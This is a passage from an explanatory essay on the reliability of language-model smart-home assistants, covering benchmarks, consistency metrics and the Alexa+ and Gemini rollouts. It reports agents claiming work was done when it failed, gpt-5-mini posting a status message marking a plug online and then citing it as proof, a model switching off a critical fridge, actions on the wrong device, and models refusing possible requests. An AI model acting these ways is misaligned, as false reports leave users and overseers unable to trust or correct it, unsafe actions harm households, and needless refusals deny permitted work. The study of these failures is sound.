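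Next, the model chooses a device. The homes in Guo and colleagues' test set had 117 devices on average, and the errors they wanted to train away included choosing the wrong room or device. *Proactive Rejection and Grounded Execution* (Jin, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two bedroom lamps. If one is already on, "turn on the lamp" should make the assistant switch on the other without asking. If both are off, the assistant should ask which one. This is sensible, but the same request can now lead to an action one evening and a question the next, depending on whether a lamp was already on, which the person may not have noticed.

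In *SMH-Bench*, models completed fewer tasks in bigger homes. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 95.3% in small apartments to 83.8% in a home with 135 devices, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B fell from 73.3% to 46.7%. Models handled vague requests better when they could look things up and ask questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled 61.3% of these requests when it had to answer in one go from a summary of the home, and 91.3% when it could query devices first.

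The model then writes the tool call, which for the lamp could be `living_room.lamp.set_brightness(40)`. The model can get the number wrong. In one test, GPT-4o had to lower a media player's volume by 3 from 28, but set it to 20 instead of 25. The model can also get the format wrong, in which case the device software may reject the command.

A rejected command is often harmless. *SimuHome* (Seo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models in a simulated home whose devices follow Matter, an industry standard for smart-home equipment. For four models examined closely, over 40% of the successes on direct commands began with an invalid tool call, which the model corrected after reading the error message. The person would notice only the delay, but it can be long. Direct commands took GPT-4.1 about 23 seconds on average and GPT-5.1 about 79. Home Assistant had already considered eight seconds too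 long to wait for a light. Someone who gives up waiting and repeats "make it dimmer" may dim the lamp twice.

Finally, the assistant tells the person what happened. A template-based assistant can have a fixed reply for each outcome. A language model composes its reply in the same way as any other text, so the reply can contradict the result of the command even if the software shows it that result. This hardly matters for a lamp in the living room, because the person can see it. If the request was about the heating or a plug in the garage, the reply may be their only information about the outcome.

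### Requests that the assistant should refuse

People ask for things a home cannot do. They misspeak, forget that the dehumidifier is in another room, or assume that the oven has a remote control. *HomeBench* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, that includes many such requests. It has 100 simulated homes with at least 47 devices each. A request may involve one device or several, and it may be possible, impossible or partly possible. For every impossible part, the correct output is an error code.

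Li and colleagues tested 13 models, first with instructions alone and then with four worked examples added to the prompt. A request counts as a success only if every operation in it is right. The table gives some of the results.

| Model | One device, possible | One device, impossible | Several, all possible | Several, all impossible | Several, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47% | 79% | 14% | 0% | 2% |
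| GPT-4o, with examples | 74% | 87% | 46% | 62% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71% | 39% | 45% | 0% | <1% |
| DeepSeek-V3, with examples | 80% | 59% | 55% | 11% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 30% | 0% | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, with examples | 67% | 14% | 38% | 0% | <1% |
| o3-mini, with examples | 84% | 88% | 58% | 64% | 38% |

The paper's abstract highlights GPT-4o's 0% score on requests for several impossible actions, but this probably overstates how badly it did. GPT-4o scored 55% on the same requests under a measure that gives credit for each correct operation. We would expect roughly that score if it had refused each request once as a whole, when the benchmark required a separate error code for each device. A single refusal would have been enough for a household. The small Qwen model is more worrying, because even with examples it tried to carry out most of the impossible single-device requests.

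High refusal scores can also mislead, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on impossible requests. Without examples, GPT-4o refused 79% of the impossible single-device requests but carried out only 47% of the possible ones. In one case it returned an error when asked to set a bedroom light to 50%, apparently because the light was off.

Newer models do better. *CoEvo-RSI* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent large models on HomeBench's multi-device requests. When every instruction in a request was impossible, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Max handled the request correctly 85% of the time, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 84%, MiniMax-M3 66% and GLM-5.3 65%. The test set has only 97 such requests, so 85% means 15 errors. The paper does not report results for requests that mix possible and impossible instructions, where the best score in 2025 was o3-mini's 38%.

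When a model fails to refuse an impossible request, it sometimes operates a similar device somewhere else. Jin and colleagues call this "forced grounding". In their example, a user asked to set the store room's dehumidifier to 0, but the home had no such device. SAGE, an older smart-home agent, turned down the dehumidifier in the study instead. Similarly, Seo and colleagues saw GPT-4.1 run the living room heat pump when asked to warm the kitchen with a heat pump that did not exist. The person in the kitchen notices no change, and someone in the living room feels it getting warm without knowing why. A template-based assistant would more likely have reported that it could not find the device.

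Jin and colleagues' remedy has two stages. A language model first judges whether the request makes sense for this home. Fixed rules then check that each tool call names an existing room, a device in that room and a function the device has. With the same small Qwen model, the remedy raised correct refusals of impossible single-device requests from 14% to 87%, but lowered success on possible ones from 67% to 50%.

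The fixed rules seem to account for most of the refusals of impossible requests. In a separate test on 1,000 requests, the system refused 89% of the impossible ones with the first stage and 83% without it. But rules of this kind cannot catch the store-room error. The study exists, it has a dehumidifier, and the dehumidifier has an intensity setting, so the tool call passes all three checks. The checks only test whether an action is possible, so finding the error requires comparing the call with the person's words.

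### Noticing that something is wrong

Apart from refusing impossible requests, an assistant may also need to notice problems that nobody has mentioned, such as a humidifier that is running while the humidity keeps falling. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested this ability by giving models 4,400 descriptions of homes, half of them normal. Some described all the devices at one moment, and others described how devices had changed over time.

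On snapshots, GPT-5 caught 69% of the problems and raised a false alarm on 5.5% of the normal homes. Gemini 3 Pro caught 85% but raised false alarms on 30%. On histories, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best on the paper's main score, which combines the share of problems caught with the share of alarms that were right. It caught 91% of the problems but also flagged 78% of the normal homes, for a score of 67.6%. Since half the homes were normal, a program that always raised the alarm would have scored 66.7%.

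The models were also poor at identifying which devices were at fault. Zou and colleagues measured the overlap between the devices a model identified and those at fault, with 1 as a perfect match. The best scores were 0.49 on snapshots and 0.37 on histories. These models are about a year old and newer ones may do better, but the results are a reason not to rely on a model's general assessment that nothing is wrong in the home.

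### Nine models in a power cut

In *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators*, Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez (2026) gave language models a longer job, running a simulated home through a power cut using a live copy of Home Assistant and more than 90 tools. Before the cut, each model could charge an electric car whose battery would then power the house. During the cut, it had to keep the fridge and other critical devices running without draining the battery. Afterwards, it had to return every device to its earlier state.

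The researchers caused the power cut by marking all the devices as offline. When power returned, each device either resumed normally or came back switched off, reset, on the wrong setting or unreachable. Every run had at least one fault to fix, and the model had at most ten minutes and 30 steps.

The experiment tested nine models on 15 versions of the scenario, each with four hours' warning, one hour's warning and none. Each combination was run with two prompts, for a total of 810 runs. The baseline prompt was an instruction to act like the operator of a power grid, and the other was a longer prompt written by an optimisation program.

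| Model | Faults fixed, baseline prompt | Faults fixed, optimised prompt | Device status correct during the cut, baseline prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 96% | 94% | 97% |
| qwen3.8-27b | 94% | 94% | 99% |
| gemma-4-31b | 82% | 85% | 84% |
| gpt-5-mini | 81% | 89% | 99% |
| gemma-4-26b-a4b | 76% | 72% | 70% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 56% | 29% | 86% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 37% | 4% | 75% |
| mistral-small-3.2-24b | 30% | 23% | 67% |
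| gpt-5-nano | 20% | 13% | 39% |

The optimised prompt did not reliably help with repairs. For six models, it left more charge in the car but met less of the critical devices' demand. With qwen3.8-27b, for example, the share of critical demand met fell from 84% to 62%. Someone who rewrote the instructions to look after the car better would have no reason to expect the critical devices to get less power.

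Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez read the logs and sorted the failures into six types, including inaction, reliance on assumptions, and applying the right rule at the wrong time. In a case of inaction, gpt-oss-120b had four hours' warning and recommended charging the car, but did not charge it because it wrongly concluded that it had no tool to do so. Other models relied on their own earlier notes instead of looking up a device's history. The optimised prompt said not to charge the car while it was powering the house, and deepseek-v4.1-flash still followed this rule after the power had returned.

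The fourth type is trouble with tools. Gemma-4-26b-a4b had difficulty finding the right command to turn devices back on, then gave the command a list instead of a single name, and succeeded on the third attempt. The fifth type is drifting out of the role. When a disaster alert arrived, gpt-5-nano treated it as a software fault and drafted a bug report.

The last type is unsafe action. In one run, gpt-oss-20b switched off the fridge to save power, although the home's settings marked it as critical. In another, a television's plug did not reconnect after the cut. Devices in this home reported whether they were online through a shared message system, and Home Assistant displayed the most recently posted status. The model gpt-5-mini posted a message marking the plug as online. Later it checked the plug's status, found "online", and treated this as proof that the plug was working again.

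The paper does not count how often each type occurred. It also used a single test home, and none of the nine models was among the strongest available in November 2026. Still, gpt-5-mini was one of the better performers, fixing 81% of faults and giving almost perfect status reports during the cut. A household that had seen it do well would have had little reason to doubt it about the plug.

### Reports of work that did not happen

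*MCAIR* (2026) gives a formal definition of a false completion report. Let $\phi_{\text{exec}}$ be 1 if the agent completed the task and 0 if it did not, and let $\phi_{\text{report}}$ be 1 if its final report claims that it did. The report is false in the harmful direction when

$$\phi_{\text{exec}} < \phi_{\text{report}}$$

Under this definition, an agent that fails and admits it is being faithful.

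Several 2026 studies have measured such reports, mostly in office and programming tasks. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents operated simulated personal apps, and a database recorded what they changed. Agents that explicitly signalled when they had finished claimed success in 75.8% of their failures. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) examined how agents reviewed sets of files. In 67.9% of runs, the agent left at least one required file unopened. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a full review or did not mention the unopened files.

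*VAmoS Bench* (2026) tested agents that handle customers' phone calls about payment cards, a setting closer to a spoken home assistant. A review of 1,290 failed test criteria found at least 27 cases (2.1%) in which the agent said something that its own tool record did not support. The reviewers counted only explicit contradictions, yet 10 of the 11 agents had at least one. These studies count different things, so their figures are not comparable, but all of them show that the problem is not confined to one or two models.

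These failures often have simple causes. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined 469 failed runs in which commercial models had made no tool call. In 462 of them, the model had written both an action and a final answer in the same response. The surrounding software checked for a final answer first, so it ended the run without carrying out the action. The answer described the result the model expected. A different interface can avoid much of this, so the failure rates reflect the whole product, not just the model.

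An agent can also check its work and still be wrong. *Incident-Arena* (2026) tested an agent on a database fault that came back about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported the fault as fixed after running a test that happened to succeed just before the fault returned. When the fault stayed fixed, all 17 reports were correct.

*OfficePrism* (2026) describes an agent that had to turn off an email auto-reply. It chose the right account and tool, but entered text in a setting where the software treated any text as "on". The auto-reply stayed on, and the agent quoted the text it had entered as evidence of success.

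Developers can easily miss all this. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that most tests of tool use score only whether the task succeeded, so an invented result and an admission of failure both get zero.

### What a false report does to a mental model

People correct their mental models when something they expected doesn't happen. Suppose someone asks the assistant to switch on the garage plug that powers a freezer, and the command fails. If the assistant reports the failure, the person can go to the garage and press the button on the plug, and they learn that the assistant can't operate it. Even if the assistant says nothing, they may go and check.

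If the assistant says "done" when the command has failed, users have a reason not to check. They also count the request as a success, so they now believe the assistant can control the plug and will rely on this next time. They may find the thawed freezer days later, when a blown fuse or a careless relative seems as likely a cause as the failed command. Unlike a plain failure, the false report removes the evidence that would have corrected their mental model and replaces it with evidence for the mistake.

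A short calculation shows how little "done" can be worth. Suppose an agent completes a share $p$ of requests and always reports its successes, but also reports a share $b$ of its failures as successes. The chance that a report of "done" is true is then

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,b}$$

If $b$ is 0, the chance that a request reported as "done" was completed is 100%. If the agent completes 80% of requests and $b$ is 75.8%, as in the study of personal apps, the chance is 84%. Hearing "done" should then raise a person's confidence from 80% to 84%, but someone who takes the word at face value will be 100% confident.

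Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez warn that the false entry will also mislead automations that act on a device's status, and that this would matter much more for a medical device or a security camera than for a television plug.

### Reading the state from somewhere the model cannot write

The model did check the television plug, but it was reading its own message, so telling it to check its work would not have helped. The remedy is to read the device's state from a source that the model cannot write to. In that home, the model would be allowed to read status messages but not post them. A meter that measures whether current is flowing through the plug would be better still. Ordinary software can then compare the reading with the request and decide whether the assistant may say "done".

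A second language model that reads the first one's log is not a good substitute. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, such judges tended to rate a task as successful when the log was confidently worded. For the personal apps, where there was no wording to go by, they did little better than chance and tended to rate long sequences of actions as successful.

The benchmarks already check device states this way. SMH-Bench compares the simulated home before and after each request and fails a model that changed anything it should have left alone. A real assistant could make the same comparison and report every device that changed. A report such as "I turned down the dehumidifier in the study" would have revealed the store-room error at once.

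The check has to suit the device. A single reading can come before the device has finished changing, or catch a success that doesn't last, as happened with the recurring database fault. In SimuHome, GPT-4.1 often set lights to fade over two or three seconds, so they failed a check made immediately after the command. Waiting three more seconds before checking raised its success rate on indirect requests, such as complaints about the light or the humidity, from 44% to 62%. The check also has to test what the setting does, because in the auto-reply case the stored text looked right.

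Scheduled actions need a check at the time they run. SimuHome, like many real systems, confirms only that it has registered a schedule and sends no message if the commands later fail. When Seo and colleagues had agents review their own schedules, the agents recovered from at most 18.5% of their errors on one type of task and from none on another. When the system immediately reported that the commands had failed, the agents recovered from between 55% and 67% of their errors.

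Some devices cannot supply an independent reading. A lamp may report only the last setting it received, which shows that the command arrived but not that the bulb is lit. Without a light sensor in the room, the assistant can truthfully say only that it sent the command.

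## Why the same request can give different results

An assistant that reports its actions truthfully can still be hard to predict, because the same request may lead to a different action the next time. In the formula $y = h_v(x, c, r)$, the action $y$ can change with the random draw $r$, the context $c$, or small differences in the request and the state of the home, $x$, even when the model version $v$ is fixed. Calculations on the server add some variation that the formula leaves out.

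### Sampling and temperature

Suppose a model has written `living_room.lamp.set_brightness(` and the next item is a number. The model gives 40 a probability of 70% and 20 a probability of 30%. If the software samples from these probabilities, someone who says "make it dimmer in here" every evening will get the darker setting, 20, on about three evenings in ten.

Developers control this with a setting called temperature. At temperature $T$, the software replaces each probability $p_i$ with

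$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At $T = 1$, the probabilities stay the same. At $T = 0.5$, the probability of choosing 40 rises from 70% to 84%. As $T$ approaches zero, the probability of the most likely option approaches 100%, so "temperature zero" means that the software always picks that option, which removes the deliberate randomness.

### Variation at temperature zero

Language-model services give varying answers even at temperature zero. Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines traced the cause in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025).

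Computers store most values with a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. With three digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But if the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A language model computes its probabilities using a huge number of such sums.

He found that the order of the additions depends mainly on how many requests the server handles together. Servers group requests from different users into batches, and the software splits up the sums differently for large and small batches. Many engineers had assumed that the order changes because the parallel parts of a processor finish at unpredictable times, but repeating one large multiplication 1,000 times on the same processor gave exactly the same result each time. If the server received the same set of requests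 again, it would return the same answers. But users cannot see how busy the server is, so the variation looks random to them.

To measure the effect, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, an open model, at temperature zero. The 1,000 answers included 80 different versions. They were all identical for the first 102 words and word fragments, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". He then rewrote the calculations so that their order no longer depended on the batch size, and all 1,000 answers were identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, this change raised the time for 1,000 requests from 26 to 42 seconds, although Thinking Machines had done little to optimize the new code. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan et al. (2025) instead propose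 storing the model's numbers in 16 bits but calculating in 32 to reduce rounding error.

Rounding can change the model's choice only when two options are almost tied. The tool call for a lamp is much shorter than the stretch of text that all the Feynman answers shared, so a model that writes the call directly should rarely be affected. The risk is greater for a model that reasons at length before acting, because one changed word can change the reasoning that follows. A home hub that runs its own model and handles one request at a time should avoid most of this variation, since its batch size never changes.

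### Context and wording

The prompt in *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?* also lists the colour of the bedroom light. If someone changes that colour, the model receives a different prompt even when the request is still "make it dimmer in here". The colour should not affect the resulting brightness, but it could. Stored preferences like those Guo and colleagues describe change the prompt too.

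Earlier conversation matters most when people speak briefly, as they tend to do once they assume the listener knows what they mean. *PEC-Home* (2026) tested models on home commands with progressively less detail. No model could accurately carry out the intended actions from the shortened commands alone. Larger models made better use of the earlier dialogue, but this advantage shrank sharply for the shortest commands. A household that shortens its commands as it gets used to an assistant therefore makes them more dependent on context.

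People also rarely repeat a request word for word. A language model accepts far more phrases than a template-based assistant, but it does not handle all of them equally well. *Trail* (2026) tested small models in a home with only four devices, two of them light bulbs, and found that the models could misread ambiguous requests. Slang and multiple commands in one sentence made the errors worse.

### Two devices with the same error rate

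Whether people can adapt to a device's failures depends partly on whether the failures repeat. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this with outcome consistency, which is how far repeated attempts at the same task all succeed or all fail. They run each of $T$ tasks several times and write $\hat{p}_t$ for the share of successes on task $t$. Outcome consistency is then

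$$C = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(2\hat{p}_t - 1)^2$$

A task scores 1 if it always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Four successes in five attempts score only 0.36, so a single odd result lowers the score a lot.

Imagine two voice-controlled devices, each with fifty phrases that a household uses equally often. Device A fails at random on 2% of attempts, whatever the phrase. Device B always fails on one phrase and always succeeds on the other 49.

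| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 98% | 98% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.92 | 1 |
| Phrases that work three times out of three | 94% | 98% |
| Phrases that work at least once in three tries | over 99.9% | 98% |

For device A, $(2 \times 0.98 - 1)^2 \approx 0.92$. The last two rows use measures from *TRACE* (2026), a study of in-car assistants. *TRACE* treats a gap between these two measures as a sign of inconsistency. The gap is about six percentage points for device A and zero for device B.

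Someone who uses device B will eventually say the phrase that fails. They repeat it, it fails again, and they try other words. If another phrase works, they can use it from then on and avoid the fault.

Users of device A have nothing comparable to learn. When a request fails, repeating it works 98% of the time. Rephrasing it also works 98% of the time, so a person who rephrases may wrongly blame the first wording. A run of successes is no more informative, because the chance of ten in a row is $0.98^{10} \approx 0.82$, and the chance of fifty in a row is still more than a third. At 20 requests a day, device A fails about once every two and a half days for as long as the household owns it.

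Device A does have one advantage, because trying again nearly always works. For a lamp, retrying may be less trouble than remembering which phrase to avoid. But retrying helps little if nobody notices the failure, or if the device has unlocked a door that should have stayed locked.

People may not be able to learn where a device fails even if it scores 1, because its error boundary may be more complex than device B's. An experiment described later tests how random errors affect what people learn.

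### Fifteen models, tested repeatedly

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service. The agent has to change or cancel bookings in an airline's database while following the airline's rules. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the study used only the other 26.

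The models dated from March 2024 to May 2026. Each attempted every task five times, at temperature zero where the provider allowed this. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, ran on their default settings. To vary the conditions, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each task in five ways that imitated casual typing, with abbreviations and minor typos. In other runs, the test software renamed data fields and changed date formats, or gave each tool call a 20% chance of failing. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100.

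Prompt robustness compares the agent's accuracy on the reworded tasks with its accuracy on the originals:

$$R_{\text{prompt}} = \min\left(\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{para}}}{\text{Acc}_0},\, 1\right)$$

This measure uses totals, so it can miss changes on individual tasks. An agent that solved ten tasks in the original wording and ten different ones after rewording would score a perfect 1.

Calibration measures how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate. The researchers sort the $N$ results into groups by confidence. If group $b$ has $n_b$ results, with mean confidence $\bar{c}_b$ and success rate $\bar{y}_b$, then

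$$P_{\text{cal}} = 1 - \sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\left|\bar{y}_b - \bar{c}_b\right|$$

An agent that always states 90% confidence and succeeds 60% of the time scores 0.7 for calibration. A well-calibrated agent may still be unable to tell which tasks it will fail, so the study also measures discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5.

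The study's main finding is that overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months, while accuracy rose steadily. Overall reliability is an average of consistency, robustness and the quality of the confidence ratings. Reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Anthropic's Claude models. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA.

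Many models still had trouble with reworded requests, particularly on GAIA, although the newest generally did somewhat better. By contrast, most models scored close to 1 when tool calls failed, but this may overstate how well they handle failures. In the paper's outline of the test software, the software retries a failed call up to three times before it returns an error, so only about 2% of all calls would leave the agent with an error to handle.

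Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. On a household device, the assistant could open the door before switching off the alarm. The amount of computing agents used also varied widely, especially on GAIA, which could mean that the same household request takes much longer on some days than on others.

A model's accuracy and consistency can diverge, as the airline-task scores in the table show. The scores come from the researchers' pages for *Claude 3 Haiku*, *GPT-5.2* and *GPT-5.5*.

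| | Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024) | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | GPT-5.5 (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Outcome consistency | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Prompt robustness | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

GPT-5.5 succeeded almost four times as often as Claude 3 Haiku but was only slightly more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found more generally that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models have more ways to approach a task, so their runs differ more. Another reason is that the formula gives a high score to an agent that fails every time, even though such an agent would be useless to a household. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the researchers' results page, the least accurate of the 15 agents solved 16.7% of tasks but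 had the fifth-highest outcome consistency. A model that went from always failing to always succeeding would have the same consistency score, so "small reliability gains" do not necessarily mean small benefits to users.

Scores from the study's preprint should not be compared with these. They are too low because the original formula contained a statistical error that gave zero to any task whose runs did not all have the same result. The researchers corrected this for the final version and also closed several loopholes through which agents could find GAIA's answers. Five runs are still few for judging a single task. A task with a true success rate of 50% should score 0, but with five runs it will score 0.2 on average.

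The newest models in the study are GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all from April or May 2026. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Princeton lists no results for Claude Opus 4.8 or anything later, so the study doesn't show whether consistency has improved since.

### Does enough capability make consistency redundant?

A model that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent. The formula partly supports the argument that researchers should concentrate on accuracy and let consistency follow. If a model's average success rate is $a$, its outcome consistency is at least $(2a-1)^2$, the value it has when every task succeeds equally often. This minimum is only 0.04 at 60% accuracy, so consistency could be almost anything, but it rises to 0.92 at 98% and above 0.99 at 99.9%.

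Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for a perfectly accurate model, but reply that current models are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep designing harder ones. Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways. Developers can find the fault and put safeguards around it if a model always fails on the same tasks, but not if it fails on different tasks each time.

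In *New Paper*, a post about the preprint, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan say they think an agent working alone where mistakes have serious consequences would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999% before consistency stopped mattering. They doubt that language-model agents are on track to reach that level. They acknowledge that reliability could be improving quickly in absolute terms, even if accuracy is improving faster. But they expect each tenfold reduction in failures to be about as hard as the one before, so they don't believe a straight-line projection of their early results, which would reach perfect reliability in three years.

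For a household making 20 requests a day, 99.9% accuracy means a failure about every 50 days, and 99.999% means one about every 14 years. I would accept the first rate for a lamp, because the person will see the failure and can ask again, but not for a front-door lock. So the objection succeeds for some devices well before models are perfect, but it may not succeed for others for a long time.

People also don't always want consistency. The researchers give the example of a brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time. At home, someone who asks for relaxing music may be glad to hear a different album each evening.

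### From airline bookings to light switches

Short device commands probably give more consistent results than the tasks in the study. GPT-5.5 had a higher overall consistency score on the airline tasks (0.84) than on GAIA's open-ended ones (0.61). Rabanser and colleagues explain a similar difference in prompt robustness by the small number of action sequences that make sense in the airline system, which limits the damage from a misreading. On GAIA, an agent that misunderstands a reworded question may search in a completely different direction. Switching on a lamp allows even fewer sensible actions than changing a flight.

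A short command also gives errors less chance to accumulate. If each step succeeds independently 99.5% of the time, a task with 20 steps succeeds only about 90% of the time. Some of the variation in the study may also have come from sources outside the agents that don't apply to a lamp, such as web pages changing between runs or a simulated customer phrasing the conversation differently each time.

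Other differences, however, could make household assistants less reliable than these tests suggest. Rabanser and colleagues note that temperature zero may make agents look more reliable than they are in products that use sampling. Their reworded requests were typed, so the tests leave out background noise and misheard words. Some household requests are also more like a GAIA task than like flipping a switch. "Make it cosy for dinner", for example, leaves the assistant to choose the devices and their settings.

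Results for one product may not hold for another, even if both use the same model. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact configuration tested, including the prompt and the tools. By that standard, the airline results are a reason to test a home assistant for consistency, but we cannot use them to predict how consistent it will be.

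Tests of home assistants often run everything several times but report only averages. *Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* used 55 direct commands, 32 automation rules and ten questions about devices, and averaged the results over three runs. *AdaHome* (2026), which used a home with 12 devices, also reports how much the score varied across three runs. Neither the average nor the variation would distinguish device A from device B. In a test of 1,000 commands, device A's total score would typically vary by less than half a percentage point from run to run, even though different commands would fail each time.

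The closest existing test is CAR-bench, which simulates an in-car assistant. According to *Policy as Code* (2026), it has 58 tools, 19 rules that the assistant must follow and 254 public tasks, and its main score counts a task only if the assistant succeeds in all three trials. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites an earlier finding from τ-bench that agents with a 60% success rate on single attempts may manage only 25% when they have to succeed repeatedly. The figure would have stayed at 60% if those agents had always failed on the same tasks.

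Three trials are enough to expose common failures, but not those of device A, where 94% of phrases would pass all three. To have a 95% chance of seeing a particular phrase fail, a tester would need to repeat it about 150 times. A household that makes 20 requests a day, spread evenly over 50 phrases, would take about a year to repeat each phrase that often.

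## What happened when Amazon and Google rebuilt their home assistants

Since 2025, Amazon and Google have been replacing the template-based assistants on their smart speakers with ones built on language models. Many affected households had been using the old commands for years. Much of the public evidence about the change comes from product reviews, forum posts and the companies' own lists of fixes. It shows a wide range of failures, but often not what caused them or how common they were.

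### Who switched, and who could switch back

Amazon began rolling out Alexa+, its language-model assistant, in March 2025 through an early-access programme. Around the end of the year, it began upgrading members of Prime, its paid subscription, without asking them. On 30 December, PiunikaWeb (2025) described complaints about forced upgrades. According to TechRadar's *Amazon is pushing Alexa+ upgrades on Prime members*, members could not opt out beforehand, but they could return to the old assistant by saying "Alexa, exit Alexa+". In February 2026, Amazon made Alexa+ available to everyone in the US. It was included with Prime at no extra cost and was $19.99 a month without it, according to Amazon (2026).

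Many users noticed the upgrade only when Alexa's voice or behaviour felt different, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon Starts Auto-Upgrading Prime Members to Alexa+ Without Warning*. Until then, they had no reason to think their mental model of the assistant was out of date.

Google let households choose whether to switch to its new assistant, Gemini for Home. It opened early access in late October 2025, and by 27 May 2026 almost any existing user in 19 countries could switch. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* warns that a home that has switched cannot go back to Google Assistant. The switch applies to everyone who lives there, including people who had no say in it. A speaker that can't yet run Gemini will switch automatically once it becomes compatible, which could be months after the household chose to switch.

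Households that prefer the old Google Assistant can keep it only until 2 August 2027, when Google will retire it on home devices (Schenck, 2026, *Google Assistant will stop working on smart speakers and displays*).

In the meantime, one home can contain both Google Assistant and Gemini. *I replaced Google Assistant with Gemini across my smart home* (Grush, 2026) describes a JBL smart display that stayed on Google Assistant after the rest of the household switched. It still controlled the home fairly well but more often failed to understand other requests. Someone in such a home may need to word requests differently in different rooms, and the speakers look the same as they did before. Google suggests asking the assistant who it is, or checking the name of its voice in the app. Google Assistant's voices are named after colours, such as Red, and Gemini's after plants, such as Pothos. Few people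 will remember that when asking for the lights, so mode confusion can easily occur.

### What improved

The new assistants accept much freer wording. Daniel Wroclawski used Alexa+ at home from October 2025 for Consumer Reports' *Alexa+ Is the Upgrade Amazon’s Assistant Desperately Needed* (2025). He could ask for "the light over the sink" without remembering the lamp's exact name. When he remarked that the bathroom was damp, Alexa+ turned on the exhaust fan. It also understood his five-year-old son, whereas the old Alexa had regularly failed to because of his pauses and repeated words.

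Routines, which are stored sets of actions, became easier to create. Wroclawski asked for the backyard lights to come on if a camera detected motion in the middle of the night, and Alexa+ created a routine that did this between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. With the old Alexa, he would have had to build it from menus and checkboxes. In *How AI broke the smart home in 2025*, Jennifer Pattison Tuohy, a reviewer at The Verge, also called setting up routines by voice a huge improvement, but she found that the routines ran less reliably.

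Google's launch announcement, *Gemini for Home*, promised that Gemini would handle commands with exceptions, such as "turn off all the lights, except for the office lights". Tuohy reported in *Google says its confusing Gemini Home rollout is going just great* that some early users said they couldn't yet combine commands at all. By February 2026, Gizmodo's reviewer could give Gemini several instructions at once, but said in *New Voice Assistants Are Officially a Whiff (for Now)* that this had made little real difference.

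The same reviewer complained that Gemini took quite a bit longer than Google Assistant to process commands. In April 2026 Google announced that lights and plugs would respond up to 1.5 seconds sooner, and in November it finished rolling out another speed improvement for common commands.

Some users then changed their minds. *Gemini for Home is winning praise from new users* (Steele, 2026) quotes a Nest Mini owner who had expected Gemini to be horrible but found it great, partly because the lights responded so quickly. Another user, who had switched a year earlier, said the November update had taken their devices "from unusable to usable". If a speed improvement can change users' opinions this much, slowness must have caused much of their dissatisfaction. But others in the same discussion still complained of mistakes and inconsistency.

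### What went wrong, and what the companies fixed

In December 2025, Tuohy asked her Alexa-enabled Bosch coffee machine for a coffee, which should have run a routine she had set up. Alexa+ replied that it couldn't do that. It had not run the routine reliably since she upgraded, and it gave a different reason almost every time it failed. She concluded that the new Alexa and Google assistants were both less consistent than the old ones at basic tasks such as turning on lights and setting timers. Her evidence on Google's assistant was weaker, because she had seen Gemini's voice control only in staged demonstrations and otherwise relied on user reports.

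Wroclawski ran into more varied failures. At first, Alexa+ did not recognise the motorised curtain in his kitchen, although he had added it to the Alexa app. Weeks later it suddenly did. When he ordered an Uber, Alexa+ got both his home address and the destination wrong, yet gave his correct address when he asked for it. It recalled his mother's apple pie recipe perfectly from a photo, but two weeks later it could not find the recipe without extra prompting.

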